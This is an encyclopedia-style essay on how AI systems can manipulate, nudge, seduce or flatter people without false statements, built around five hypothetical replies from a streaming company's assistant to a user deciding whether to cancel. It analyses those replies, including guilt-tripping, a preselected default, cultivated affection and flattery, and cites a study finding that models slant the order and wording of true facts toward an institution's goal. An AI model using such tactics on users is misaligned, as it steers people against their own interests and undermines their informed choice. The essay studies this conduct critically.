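# Manipulation, Persuasion, Nudging, Seduction and Sycophancy: How AI Systems Influence People Without Saying Anything False

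## What is influence without falsehood?

Influence is any process by which one party changes what another believes, wants, feels or does. The word is neutral and covers both a doctor's explanation and a threat. People influence one another by arguing, by choosing what the other person sees first, by charm and by flattery. A conversational AI system can do all of this in text without saying anything false, though public worry about AI often concerns false statements, such as invented facts and faked recordings.

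In the second International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that hundreds of millions of people interact with AI-generated content every day. Companies with something to sell operate many of the systems involved, and the report adds that many companies are starting to place sponsored content in AI chats or to use AI agents as salespeople.

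### One question, five replies

Suppose a woman has paid $15 a month for a streaming service for six years. She has opened it twice in the past three months, and she asks the company's AI assistant whether she should cancel. The company would like her to stay. Here are five replies she might receive, and every statement in them is true.

1. The reply sets out how often she has used the service, what it costs her, which new programmes of the kind she watches arrive next month, and how she could rejoin later.
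2. The reply shows two options, "Keep my plan" and "Cancel my plan", with "Keep my plan" already selected. Cancelling takes one extra click.
3. The reply mentions that a small team makes the programmes, that cancellations cut its budget, and that two of its members lost their jobs after the last wave of them.
4. The assistant has chatted with her most evenings since spring, using her sister's name and asking after her bad knee. The reply is short and affectionate, and it points out that these conversations will end with the plan.
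5. The reply congratulates her on six years with the company, longer than nineteen in twenty subscribers, and thanks her for her loyalty.

If she stays after any of these, the assistant has influenced her, and she cannot complain that it lied. It is harder to tell whether she has some other complaint. The affectionate reply needs careful wording to stay on the list, because saying that the assistant would miss her would make a claim about its feelings that nobody can vouch for.

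### True words that deceive

Three claims about an influence are easy to confuse: that it contains no false assertion, that it involves no deception, and that it causes no false belief. One of these claims can be true of an influence when another is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This definition does not require a false statement. In one of the entry's examples, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers use the word "palter" for a true statement that someone uses to mislead.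 *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of language models' disregard for truth, classes paltering as one form of that disregard.

Deception does not need words. In Kant's example, a man packs a suitcase in plain view so that onlookers will think he is about to travel. A person can also say something false without deceiving anyone, at least if deception has to be intentional, as when a clerk quotes last year's price in good faith.

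The streaming company could easily palter. Suppose the woman asks whether she would lose her saved lists if she left. The company keeps lists for a year after a customer leaves, but it replies that some former customers have lost theirs. This is true, since some stayed away for longer than a year, but she would naturally conclude that hers will vanish at once. Although the reply contains no false assertion, it doesn't belong among the five above because it works by conveying a falsehood.

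A misleading selection or arrangement of facts is harder to spot than a palter, because no single sentence carries the false suggestion. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests whether language models slant true material when an institution has an interest in the outcome. Each of its 160 scenarios describes a person facing a decision and supplies six facts that are true within the scenario, three favouring what the institution wants and three against it. The model summarises the same facts twice. It writes one summary with instructions to be concise and support the decision. It writes the other with an assigned role in the institution and a goal, such as increasing enrolment, but no instruction to mislead.

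Across 12 model configurations, the institution's goal hardly affected which facts appeared, but it did affect their order and wording. The goal raised the share of compared pairs in which a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one by about 4 to 17 percentage points. The wording tilted towards the goal in every configuration. In the researchers' example, calling a maximum cost "just $8,900" keeps the figure but makes it sound smaller. Because these scores only compare texts with each other, they show slanted presentation but not how many readers would come away with a false belief.

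### Cohen's category

Under the traditional definition, arranging accurate facts to leave a false impression is deception. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2018) argues in *Manipulation and Deception* that this definition is too broad. For Cohen, deceiving people means convincing them of a falsehood, and some ways of intentionally causing a false belief don't involve convincing anyone. Cohen classes these as non-deceptive manipulation.

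In Cohen's leading case, a drug company knows that people associate blue with tranquillity, so it makes its tranquilliser pills blue. Buyers come to think them more potent than a rival's otherwise identical orange pills. In another case, the owner of a house makes it smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate its value. The company and the owner both intend the mistake. But a colour or a scent is neither true nor false, and no shared convention turns blueness into a claim about potency, so the company manipulates buyers without deceiving them. A man who packs a suitcase in plain view to make people wrongly think he is leaving does deceive them, because people commonly read packing as meaning "I am about to go on a journey".

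Cohen then extends the point to true statements. One shop posts a three percent surcharge for paying by credit card. A nearby shop presents the same difference as a discount for cash, and most people wrongly infer that the second shop is cheaper. Accurate information set to a jingle can work in a similar way, as can a medical disclosure so detailed that the patient can't follow it. On Cohen's account, manipulation of this kind interferes with how a person's judgment works, whereas deception feeds false information into a judgment that is otherwise working normally. But if competent listeners would take a literally true remark to convey something false, Cohen counts the remark as communicating a falsehood, so Mary still deceives John.

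By this test, most of what Giannouris and colleagues measured would fall under manipulation, since the models kept the facts and changed their order and wording. (That assumes a misled reader and an intention to mislead, and intention is a difficult notion to apply to a language model.)

Cohen concludes from this distinction that we have a negative duty not to communicate falsehoods, but at most a weaker, positive duty to make sure that other people reason well from what we truthfully convey, and often not even that. Deception therefore always counts against an act, but much manipulation, such as smiling to ease a conversation or waiting for the right moment to ask a favour, needs no excuse.

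Fallis replies in *Deceiving versus manipulating* (2024) that cases like Cohen's are even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online. If Cohen were right about the morality of these cases, much of what happens on the internet would be morally better than old-fashioned deception, which is hard to accept. Fallis also argues that Cohen's definition excludes clear cases of deception, and defends an alternative based on evidence.

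The blue pill seems a good example for Cohen, but the overlong disclosure seems a much weaker one. Most people would say that a company deceives its customers if it buries a fee in sixty pages of accurate terms so that they will believe there is no fee. Perhaps the category is real but smaller than Cohen thinks. Even if we call the act something other than deception, the customers still have a false belief that somebody planned for them to have.

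### Influence that causes no false belief

Some influence leaves the other person's beliefs accurate. In an example from *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021), a child nags his parents for an ice cream. The parents know what the child wants and why they are giving in. Peer pressure can be just as open. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) describes students of the behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner who supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. They told him nothing false, and the trick did not depend on his believing anything false about the hallway.

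These examples raise a puzzle that Noggle states in the same paper. If deceptive manipulation is wrong because it deceives, what makes non-deceptive manipulation wrong?

After the guilt reply, the subscriber might understand the team's budget accurately and stay only because leaving now feels shabby, or she might come to believe that her $15 will save somebody's job. The preselected button could lead her to think the company has judged the plan right for her, or she could press "Continue" without forming any view. The same reply can cause a false belief in one user and none in another, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether a user has formed one.

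### Between coercion and rational persuasion

Philosophers usually explain manipulation by contrasting it with coercion and rational persuasion. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, illustrates both with a woman named Valerie. Cody coerces her by demanding "your money or your life", which threatens her with a consequence for refusing that she cannot reasonably be expected to accept. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and evidence to assess, as when Rick, a charity worker, points out Valerie's moral reasons to help people in need. Deception is a separate matter because it concerns whether the resulting beliefs are true, so Cody's coercion would also be deceptive if his gun were a toy.

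Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that affects a person's decision in a faulty way, though accounts differ on what the fault is. The definition includes a fault because plenty of influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion seems harmless. Todd's example is wearing cologne on a date, which is meant to attract without prompting reflection but which few people would call manipulative. Deception is not always manipulation either. Todd doubts that a man who sends travellers to Minsk when they ask the way to Pinsk has manipulated them, although he has duped them.

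The evidence reply is rational persuasion. The guilt reply is harder to classify, because Rick also talks about people in need. Perhaps the difference is whether the feeling fits the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists the guilt trip among ten everyday tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation, but allows that making people feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulative. Cancelling a streaming service is not seriously immoral, so that exception would not cover the guilt reply.

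### What each form of influence acts on

Rational persuasion acts on a person's reasons. Three other forms of influence are easiest to tell apart by what they act on.

A nudge presents options in a way that predictably alters people's choices, without removing any option or greatly changing the money or effort it requires. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term for subtle, non-coercive influences that help people choose better. A cafeteria manager nudges by putting the healthier food at eye level. A surgeon nudges by describing an operation as having a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. The order, defaults, wording and layout of options are called choice architecture, which includes the preselected "Keep my plan". That default works like a nudge, although it serves the company's interest and perhaps not the woman's.

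Seduction arouses desire, attraction or attachment in a person who was at first unwilling or indifferent. Philosophers have mostly had sex in mind. Eric Cave's *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* defines seduction broadly as turning sexual unwillingness into willingness based on sexual desire. Tillman (2025), in *Love and Other Emotions Across Time*, finds this too narrow, because people also seduce one another into love, and because a seducer may only strengthen an existing desire. LaChance Adams, in *Simone de Beauvoir and the Ethics of Seduction*, describes seduction more broadly still, as trying to create in another person a desire to be closer to oneself. Advertisers and politicians can do that, and it seems an AI assistant can too, after someone has enjoyed talking to it for months.

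Sycophancy appeals to people's wish to think well of themselves. In AI research, the word refers to a system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users beyond what the evidence or their interests support. It often involves falsehood, as when a chatbot endorses a user's mistake, but it doesn't have to. The praise for six years of loyalty is accurate, but it has no bearing on whether the plan is worth $15 a month.

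Writers use the word "persuasion" in two ways. Tillman uses it narrowly, for changing minds by defending arguments and trading reasons. Much AI research uses it for any change in belief or behaviour, whatever produced it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, and acknowledge that researchers dispute the line between them, but their examples of "persuasive content" include both a factual rebuttal of a conspiracy theory and a phishing email. Their table of experiments on "manipulation capabilities" includes both a study in which AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories and one on political propaganda. A finding that a model is persuasive in this wide sense shows that people changed their minds, but not whether they did so for good reasons.

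### Autonomy and consent

Autonomy is a person's capacity to govern their beliefs, motives and choices through their own reflection. Cave describes a modest version, in which people act autonomously as long as others have not imposed motives on them in ways that evade or overwhelm their capacity to manage those motives. On this view, true statements can threaten autonomy, because autonomy depends on how a person's motives came about.

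Valid consent is permission that makes an otherwise wrongful act acceptable, as a patient's agreement does for surgery. The person giving it must usually be competent, informed and acting voluntarily. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though they agree far less about which influences are manipulative.

In the subscription case, the woman could consent at two points. She consents to another month's charge when she keeps her plan. She may also have consented earlier to the influence itself, for example by switching on a setting for a warmer, more encouraging assistant. A lie about the price would make her consent to the charge defective by giving her wrong information. After the guilt reply or the affectionate one, her information may be accurate, so any defect in her consent must have another source.

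## What makes an influence manipulative if nothing false is said?

If manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and that goes wrong in how it affects a decision, we still need to explain what goes wrong. Philosophers have given at least half a dozen answers. They test each one against examples, looking for manipulative influences it excludes or harmless ones it includes. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) points out that this method relies on intuitions that may belong mainly to philosophers in rich Western countries. But the method has been good at exposing weak definitions.

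### Hidden influence

Perhaps manipulators always hide something. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this version of the idea as especially influential.

The proposal works well for framing effects. The patient whose surgeon talks about survival instead of death doesn't notice the wording pushing her towards the operation. It also works for gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgment), which tends to fail once the victim sees what is going on. And it explains why manipulation seems opposed to autonomy, since people can't reflect on an influence they don't know about.

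A lot of manipulation is done openly. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* describes Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father thinks she should save the money, so he spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice feels guilty and cancels. Her father has manipulated her even if she knew exactly what he was doing and how.

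Susser and colleagues can reply that open influence of this sort isn't manipulation. According to Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, they class it as coercion or as persuasion, though perhaps persuasion by bad reasons. Coercion seems the wrong word for what Janice's father does, because she could reasonably put up with anything he threatens. "Persuasion by bad reasons" is closer, but that category would then include much of what people mean when they call a relative manipulative.

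Other philosophers say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, or at least deniable. But the child who nags for an ice cream hides no intention. Jongepier and Klenk mention a more promising defence, that people can know in the abstract that a social media feed or a first date is influencing them but forget it while they are absorbed. That may describe a long conversation with a chatbot quite well, but it doesn't account for Janice, who stays aware of the influence throughout.

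If manipulation had to be hidden, a company could stop manipulating its customers just by announcing how it influences them. Most of us would want to know whether the announcement made any difference to the customers.

### Bypassing reason

A more popular idea is that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

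*An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) gives an example of influence that involves no falsehood. People who ask to go ahead of someone at a photocopier do better if they give a reason, such as being in a rush. Research found that "because I have to make some copies" works just as well, even though everyone in the queue has to make copies. The listener responds to the form of a reason without noticing that it doesn't justify going first.

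If manipulation is defined as influence that bypasses reasoning, taking "bypass" literally excludes most everyday manipulation. Hypnosis would bypass reasoning altogether, and so would subliminal advertising if it worked as people imagine. But someone facing a guilt trip or peer pressure still thinks about what to do.

A looser definition, which counts any influence other than argument as manipulation, is far too broad. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may tell smokers nothing new, but they are not obviously manipulative. It is also not obviously manipulative to dress well for an interview, or to ask somebody to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do. Cohen adds that the looser definition would count all language as manipulation. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sneer depending on the speaker's manner, which is not an argument.

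We could instead treat fitting emotions as part of good reasoning, so that fear of a real danger doesn't bypass reason. This is sensible, but we would then have to say which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to the question we started with.

A person can also be manipulated while reasoning impeccably. Moti Gorin discusses the case of Jacques, who believes in God and is convinced that without God he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the best arguments for atheism and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James manipulated Jacques with good arguments and, as Gorin observes, nothing stopped Jacques's rational capacities from working.

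### Trickery

*Manipulative Actions* offers a way to tell good emotional appeals from bad ones. Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting, and defines manipulation as trying to move a lever away from that setting. Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters most.

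This explains how true statements can manipulate. A red herring may be accurate, but it draws a person's attention to something irrelevant. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried about losing her job. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack reminds her of possible lay-offs because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. The lay-offs are a real possibility and her fear of them is reasonable, but they have nothing to do with which family to visit.

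The same test permits many influences that a ban on non-rational influence would rule out. Describing a famine vividly to somebody who knows about it but has never taken it in can improve their emotional grasp of the facts. Noggle judges an influence by whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the other person's state of mind.

In Claudia Mills's related account, manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill objects that some manipulators offer no reasons at all. For example, people selling a house may bake cookies before an open viewing because the smell makes buyers keener. But Barnhill doesn't count it as manipulation when a bakery puts fresh cookies by an open window, presumably because the smell is evidence about the cookies but not about the house.

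Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it counts too much as manipulation. In two fictional cases, George W. Bush is unsure about some harsh policies. In the first, Dick Cheney flatters his image of himself as a man who makes tough decisions, and Bush approves them. In the second, Karl Rove tells him that approving them will help him win re-election. Rove may also be leading Bush to fall short of an ideal, by making him too self-interested, but only Cheney seems to manipulate him. Barnhill therefore limits manipulation to influence that makes people fall short of ideals in ways that are typically, or in the circumstances probably, not in their self-interest.

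Noggle's account also needs a standard for the ideal settings, and he uses the influencer's own, just as a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Werner tests this with Egon, an imaginary egoist who sincerely thinks that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. By this standard, Egon could frighten and flatter people without manipulating them. Likewise, a streaming company that honestly believed everyone should watch more television could use guilt to make them do so without manipulating them. An objective standard would avoid this result, but then we'd need to know which emotions are objectively fitting, and reasonable people disagree about that.

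An even harder problem is that some manipulation doesn't seem to involve a faulty state of mind. A parent who gives in to nagging may have accurate beliefs and no inappropriate feelings. Charm offensives and peer pressure can work the same way.

Cohen adds the case of a shrewd beggar who follows a family and waits until they enter an expensive chocolate shop to ask the father for money. The father often gives to charity and wants to set his children an example, and he would be embarrassed to buy luxury chocolates in front of a poor man, so he gives. He acts on his own values and doesn't fall short of any ideal, yet the beggar has manipulated him. I suspect some people will say the beggar merely has good timing, so nagging is the clearer counterexample.

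### Pressure

Nagging suggests a different account, in which manipulation is pressure too weak to be coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version in their 1986 book on informed consent. They describe a doctor who lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best but takes it to stay on good terms. Refusing would have been awkward, but this isn't coercion because the patient could have refused.

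The pressure account places influences on a scale from rational persuasion to coercion, with manipulation in between. It best explains sulking, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which are hard to explain as trickery.

But plenty of manipulation involves no pressure. Someone who lists the option they prefer first, knowing that order affects choices, doesn't make the others harder to choose. Most writers who discuss manipulative pressure therefore say only that it is one form of manipulation.

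Cohen argues that even when manipulation works by pressure, the strength of the pressure can't be what separates it from coercion. Suppose a gang member demands your shoes and threatens to beat you up. Then suppose a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers you a million dollars for them on the spot. You might find the money much harder to resist than the threat. But the gang member coerces you, while the rich man at most manipulates you, and we would normally treat your consent to his offer as valid.

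### Influence that doesn't follow reasons

Gorin's own account begins from cases like that of Jacques. For Gorin, manipulation is influence that deliberately "fails to track reasons", and this can happen even when the reasons are good. In the definition that Cohen quotes, deliberately getting someone to do something without coercion is manipulation if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The influencer believes that the person lacks sufficient reason to do it.
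- The influencer believes that the person has sufficient reason, but this isn't what motivates the influencer.
- The person's good reason does motivate the influencer, who nevertheless gets the person to act for some other reason.
- The influencer uses means that don't reliably track reasons, such as framing effects, powerful defaults or background music.

Jongepier and Klenk retell the example that best supports the second condition. A politician discovers that voters care about the environment and gives them excellent arguments for protecting it. They elect her, though she doesn't care about the environment. The voters have reasoned well from true premises, so this isn't manipulation under the trickery account, but she has used them. She would presumably have given them bad arguments if those had worked better.

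The condition still looks too broad. A mechanic who recommends a repair your car needs, but is thinking only of the fee, would be manipulating you. So would many honest salespeople. The condition about means is broad too, since it would cover Cohen's example of a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder.

Cohen thinks the deeper difficulty is knowing when a motive matters. Suppose David hopes to see Dina's friend at a party and expects the friend to come if Dina does. If Dina asks him whether she should go, and he truthfully says she would meet useful people there, he doesn't seem to manipulate her. But if Dina is attracted to David, and he knows it and seeks her out to tell her the same thing, he does seem to manipulate her. We have to know already that it matters who started the conversation, because we can't learn this from Gorin's definition.

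Massimo Renzo proposed a related account in 2025. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, so that those efforts fall short. The victims may fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Manipulation is distinctive because it exploits the victim's practical agency, the capacity to choose and act for reasons, to undermine that same agency. Unlike a hypnotist, a manipulator depends on the victim's judgment. Iago, for example, needs Othello to weigh the supposed evidence of his wife's infidelity, draw a conclusion and act on it.

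This seems to me a better description of manipulation than "bypassing", because most victims of manipulation do think about what they are doing. But we still have to decide which reasons count. People have moral reasons and self-interested ones, and the reasons they have may differ from those they believe they have. A guilt trip that leads someone to make a generous donation interferes with their self-interested reasons, but it may not interfere with their moral ones. Jacques is also a puzzle for Renzo, because Jacques responds properly to every argument he hears.

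### Noggle's mistake account

Trickery and pressure each explain cases of manipulation that the other can't. A definition can cover both by joining them with an "or", as Joel Rudinow more or less did in 1978 when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. But such a definition doesn't identify what the two have in common, and it would be odd if one word covered two unrelated things.

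Noggle's 2025 book, which builds on *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, argues that trickery and pressure both work by getting people to make a mistake. Trickery causes a mistaken belief, emotion or pattern of attention. Pressure causes a mistaken choice, in which people act against their own judgment about what would be best (weakness of will, or akrasia).

Incentives and threats normally work by changing which option is best. If I offer you enough for your car, selling it becomes your best option. If a robber threatens to shoot you, handing over your wallet becomes your least bad option. You make no mistake in either case. On Noggle's account, manipulative pressure is too weak to change which option is best, so it works only if the person gives in against their better judgment. A father whose daughter nags him for a new phone still thinks buying it is a bad idea,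 and a few more days of whining would be less bad than buying it, but he gives in because he wants the whining to stop.

This describes nagging well, but Cohen uses a case from Barnhill to argue that it doesn't describe all manipulative pressure. In it, you and your partner are discussing a family camping trip that you don't want to take. Your partner calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer. You now judge, correctly, that it is better to go than to disappoint them. Your partner has used pressure to manipulate you, even though giving in was sensible.

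Noggle could reply that your partner manipulated the situation, not you. Barnhill sets the camping trip aside for that reason, and *Manipulative Actions* excluded cases in which someone only changes the victim's circumstances. But the line is hard to draw. If a friend threatens to end the friendship unless you do as he asks, he changes your circumstances, since you can no longer refuse and stay friends, but he also works directly on your feelings.

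Another of Cohen's cases is harder to set aside. You can't bring yourself to decide, although you plainly think one option is best and will end up choosing it. A friend, afraid you'll miss your chance, hurries and needles you until you shout that you'll take it. This looks like manipulation by pressure, but you have chosen what you think best, which is the opposite of weakness of will.

Cohen also suspects that being somewhat easy to sway is healthy for a social animal, and that yielding to pressure is therefore not always a mistake, even when the pressure seems too slight to justify it. Noggle concedes in the encyclopedia entry that it is not yet clear whether the claim about weakness of will is convincing. At present the claim looks true of only some manipulative pressure, and the account needs it to be true of all.

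### Doing without a definition

The failure of so many definitions may suggest that manipulation can't be defined. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that many features bear on whether an influence is manipulative, but none is necessary or sufficient, and nobody can say exactly which combinations are enough. Barnhill found this view tempting and joked about falling back on it once the audience had raised seventeen counterexamples.

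Cohen's 2025 book, *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, develops the idea furthest. Manipulation, for Cohen, is a cluster concept. Its instances resemble one another as members of a family do, without all sharing any single feature. In the chapter *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, Cohen lists ten criteria. Two concern the influencer's intention, its kind and its intensity. The others are:

- getting into the other person's head
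- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the person
- whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake
- making the person a pawn in a larger plan
- how little one would expect such influence in the situation

The more of these features an influence has, the closer it comes to a typical case of manipulation. Many of them also come in degrees, so there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and ordinary influence. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism unites these features. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) argues that argument and other kinds of influence are so mixed in real life that we can't identify manipulation by separating them. Cohen argues that we instead perceive manipulation, much as we perceive that a remark is rude.

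This accounts for the photocopier, the beggar and the camping trip without requiring them to share a single feature. But the theory can't settle many disputes. If a company and its customer disagree about whether a message was manipulative, they can go through the ten criteria together and still disagree. Jongepier and Klenk also point out a moral problem. If no feature is common to all manipulation, no single moral reason can count against all of it. They don't think this makes the subject hopeless, since geologists study mountains without an exact definition of a mountain.

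Some philosophers think that for practical purposes we don't need to define manipulation. Barnhill argued in a 2022 essay that it is often more useful to find the specific feature that made people complain of manipulation, and to ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. Sophie Gibert also thinks we can answer the important moral questions without a definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition would capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right against some forms of manipulation. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) gives a working definition of manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice".

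I think this pragmatic approach is right about most practical disputes. A regulator doesn't need a theory of manipulation to decide whether a company may tell customers that cancelling will put people out of work. But someone has to know which features to look for, and the failed definitions of manipulation provide the best list we have.

### The five replies

The table applies four of the definitions above, and Noggle's mistake account, to the woman who asks whether to cancel her streaming plan. In this example, the company's designers chose each reply because it keeps customers, and they don't care whether the plan is good for her. Defenders of each account might dispute some of the entries.

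| Reply | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Failure to track reasons | Mistake account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about use, cost and new programmes | No | No | No | Yes, because of the motive | No |
| "Keep my plan" already selected | Probably | Disputed | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Guilt about the small team | No | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is excessive or she yields against her judgment |
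| Affection, and the end of the conversations | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Only if she is misled about the loss or yields against her judgment |
| Praise for six years of loyalty | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Only Gorin's account counts the evidence reply as manipulative. The reply gives Dina what she needs to decide, but the assistant's designers resemble the politician who doesn't care about the environment. If having such motives is enough for manipulation, almost any sales advice from a company's assistant is manipulative, however accurate and useful. This seems a good reason to doubt the condition about motives, at least when the customer has asked for the advice, as Dina did.

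Whether the preselected button is manipulative depends on what counts as a lapse. Noggle has argued that it is trickery to make people give weight to an irrelevant feature of a choice, such as which food is at eye level. Cohen replies that there is nothing substandard about taking the salad in front of you when your lunch break is short. The button is more clearly manipulative on the hidden influence account, because she can see it but will probably not notice its effect on her.

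The hidden influence account and the trickery account differ on guilt and praise. The guilt reply hides very little, but it may be wrong because the feeling is out of proportion to a $15 subscription. The praise is true but a red herring. It puts hardly any pressure on her, so it isn't manipulative under the pressure account.

The affectionate reply is the hardest to judge. If she enjoys the evening conversations, she would lose something by leaving, and telling her so gives her a relevant fact. She might stay without making any mistake. But the company spent months creating the attachment that now makes staying reasonable, much as the partner in the camping case created the children's excitement. By Cohen's criteria, this reply is probably the most manipulative of the five. Few people expect a streaming service to ask about their bad knee, and the reply also gets into her head, uses a vulnerability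 and serves the company.

Many of these verdicts depend on what the designers believed and wanted. Gorin's account is based on the influencer's motives, and Noggle's 1996 account on which feelings the influencer considers appropriate. If no designer had chosen the replies, and the assistant had arrived at them because its training rewarded whatever kept customers, the woman would read the same words, but it would no longer be obvious whose motives and standards to consult.

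## Can an AI system manipulate without intending to?

Most definitions of manipulation, including those of Gorin, Noggle, and Susser and colleagues, require some intention. Philosophers developed these definitions with people in mind and disagree about whether an AI system intends anything.

The disagreement matters because software can produce a message that looks manipulative but that nobody chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries variations in a platform's content, layout and notifications, and keeps those that increase some target behaviour, such as buying a product. We might call some of the results manipulation if a person had picked them. Similarly, the streaming company's assistant could come to favour the guilt reply because customers who read it tended to stay, even though nobody at the company decided to mention the lost jobs.

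### How much intention people need

Even among people, manipulation may require less intention than the definitions suggest. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate others by aiming to get them to do something while being reckless about the means. The manipulator doesn't have to intend to lead anyone astray, and may not even be aware of having that aim.

Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant gifts for relatives who she thinks give her too little attention. On Manne's account, the gifts are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Someone who thinks manipulation requires conscious intent can deny that Joan manipulates anyone, but they would probably have to say the same about a small child who sulks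 to get sweets, since the child is too young to have a complicated plan.

These cases weaken the requirement but don't remove it. Joan wants attention and gives gifts to get it, whether or not she admits this. Baron's reckless manipulator also wants something. By the same standard, an AI system doesn't need a plan to mislead anyone in order to manipulate, but it does seem to need something like an aim.

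### Whether an AI system has an aim

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, and it makes no claim about consciousness or moral status.

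Intent is hard to test for even in this sense. In one proposal that Carroll and colleagues review, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and none would have served its goals better, according to its own model of the world. But nobody can directly read a language model's goals or its model of the world. Kenton and colleagues focus on behaviour instead, defining an agent roughly as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently.

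We could test the streaming assistant this way. Suppose guilt stopped working on customers and praise began to work. If the assistant then switched to praise, that would be evidence that it was aiming to keep customers. If it kept using guilt, it might only be copying a style from its training text.

A fairly simple recommendation algorithm could pass such a test, and many philosophers would hesitate to say that it intends anything. Carroll and colleagues find no consensus on how to measure intent or on how much of it manipulation would require. (Law is no more settled, since market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.)

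### Keeping, dropping or loosening the requirement

One response is to keep the requirement of intent and conclude that machines without intentions don't manipulate, though a company can still manipulate people by using one. But the subscriber who reads the guilt reply feels the same guilt and makes the same decision whether a marketing manager or a training process produced it. It would be odd to tell her that she has nothing to complain about because no one meant it.

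Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, avoids this result by separating the act of manipulating from the condition of being manipulated. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, there would still be something wrong with how Othello came to believe in his wife's infidelity. For Klenk, people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. If a bad dream had convinced Othello, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated. Technology can enable injustice without intending anything, so it can leave people manipulated.

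This allows us to keep an intention requirement for manipulators and still recognise their victims. But we then have to say what the injustice is. The subscriber may have been wronged because a company owes honest advice to a customer who asks for it, but we would need a theory of what companies owe their customers to be sure.

The opposite response is to drop the requirement of intent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of ways to warn users, does this in practice by defining AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. Such a definition suits experimenters, who can measure a change in belief much more easily than an intention.

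If manipulation doesn't require intention, though, accidental influence can count as manipulation. In an example from Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, another person unwittingly fills Daniel with a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. This influence bypasses Daniel's rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues, who devised the case, think we must either refine the intention-free view to exclude cases like Daniel's or admit that we don't know what we mean when we say that machines manipulate us. They are optimistic about refining it.

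The encyclopedia also credits Pepp and colleagues with the compromise view that manipulation in the full sense requires intent, but technologies can manipulate in a looser sense. Sven Nyholm similarly speaks of "manipulation-like" influence. This fits how people already talk. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, points out that chatbots make it easy for us to experience their output as if somebody meant it, even when we know that nobody did.

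The compromise is easy to accept, but it leaves open whether manipulation-like influence is objectionable for the same reasons as human manipulation. It may be just as bad if manipulation is bad because of what it does to a person's decision. But if manipulation is bad because the manipulator shows disrespect, a machine without attitudes can't be guilty of it.

### Careless designers

An assistant's designers have intentions even if the assistant has none. The encyclopedia suggests we could call a system manipulative when, and because, its designers took too little care to prevent it from influencing people manipulatively. This resembles Baron's view of reckless people.

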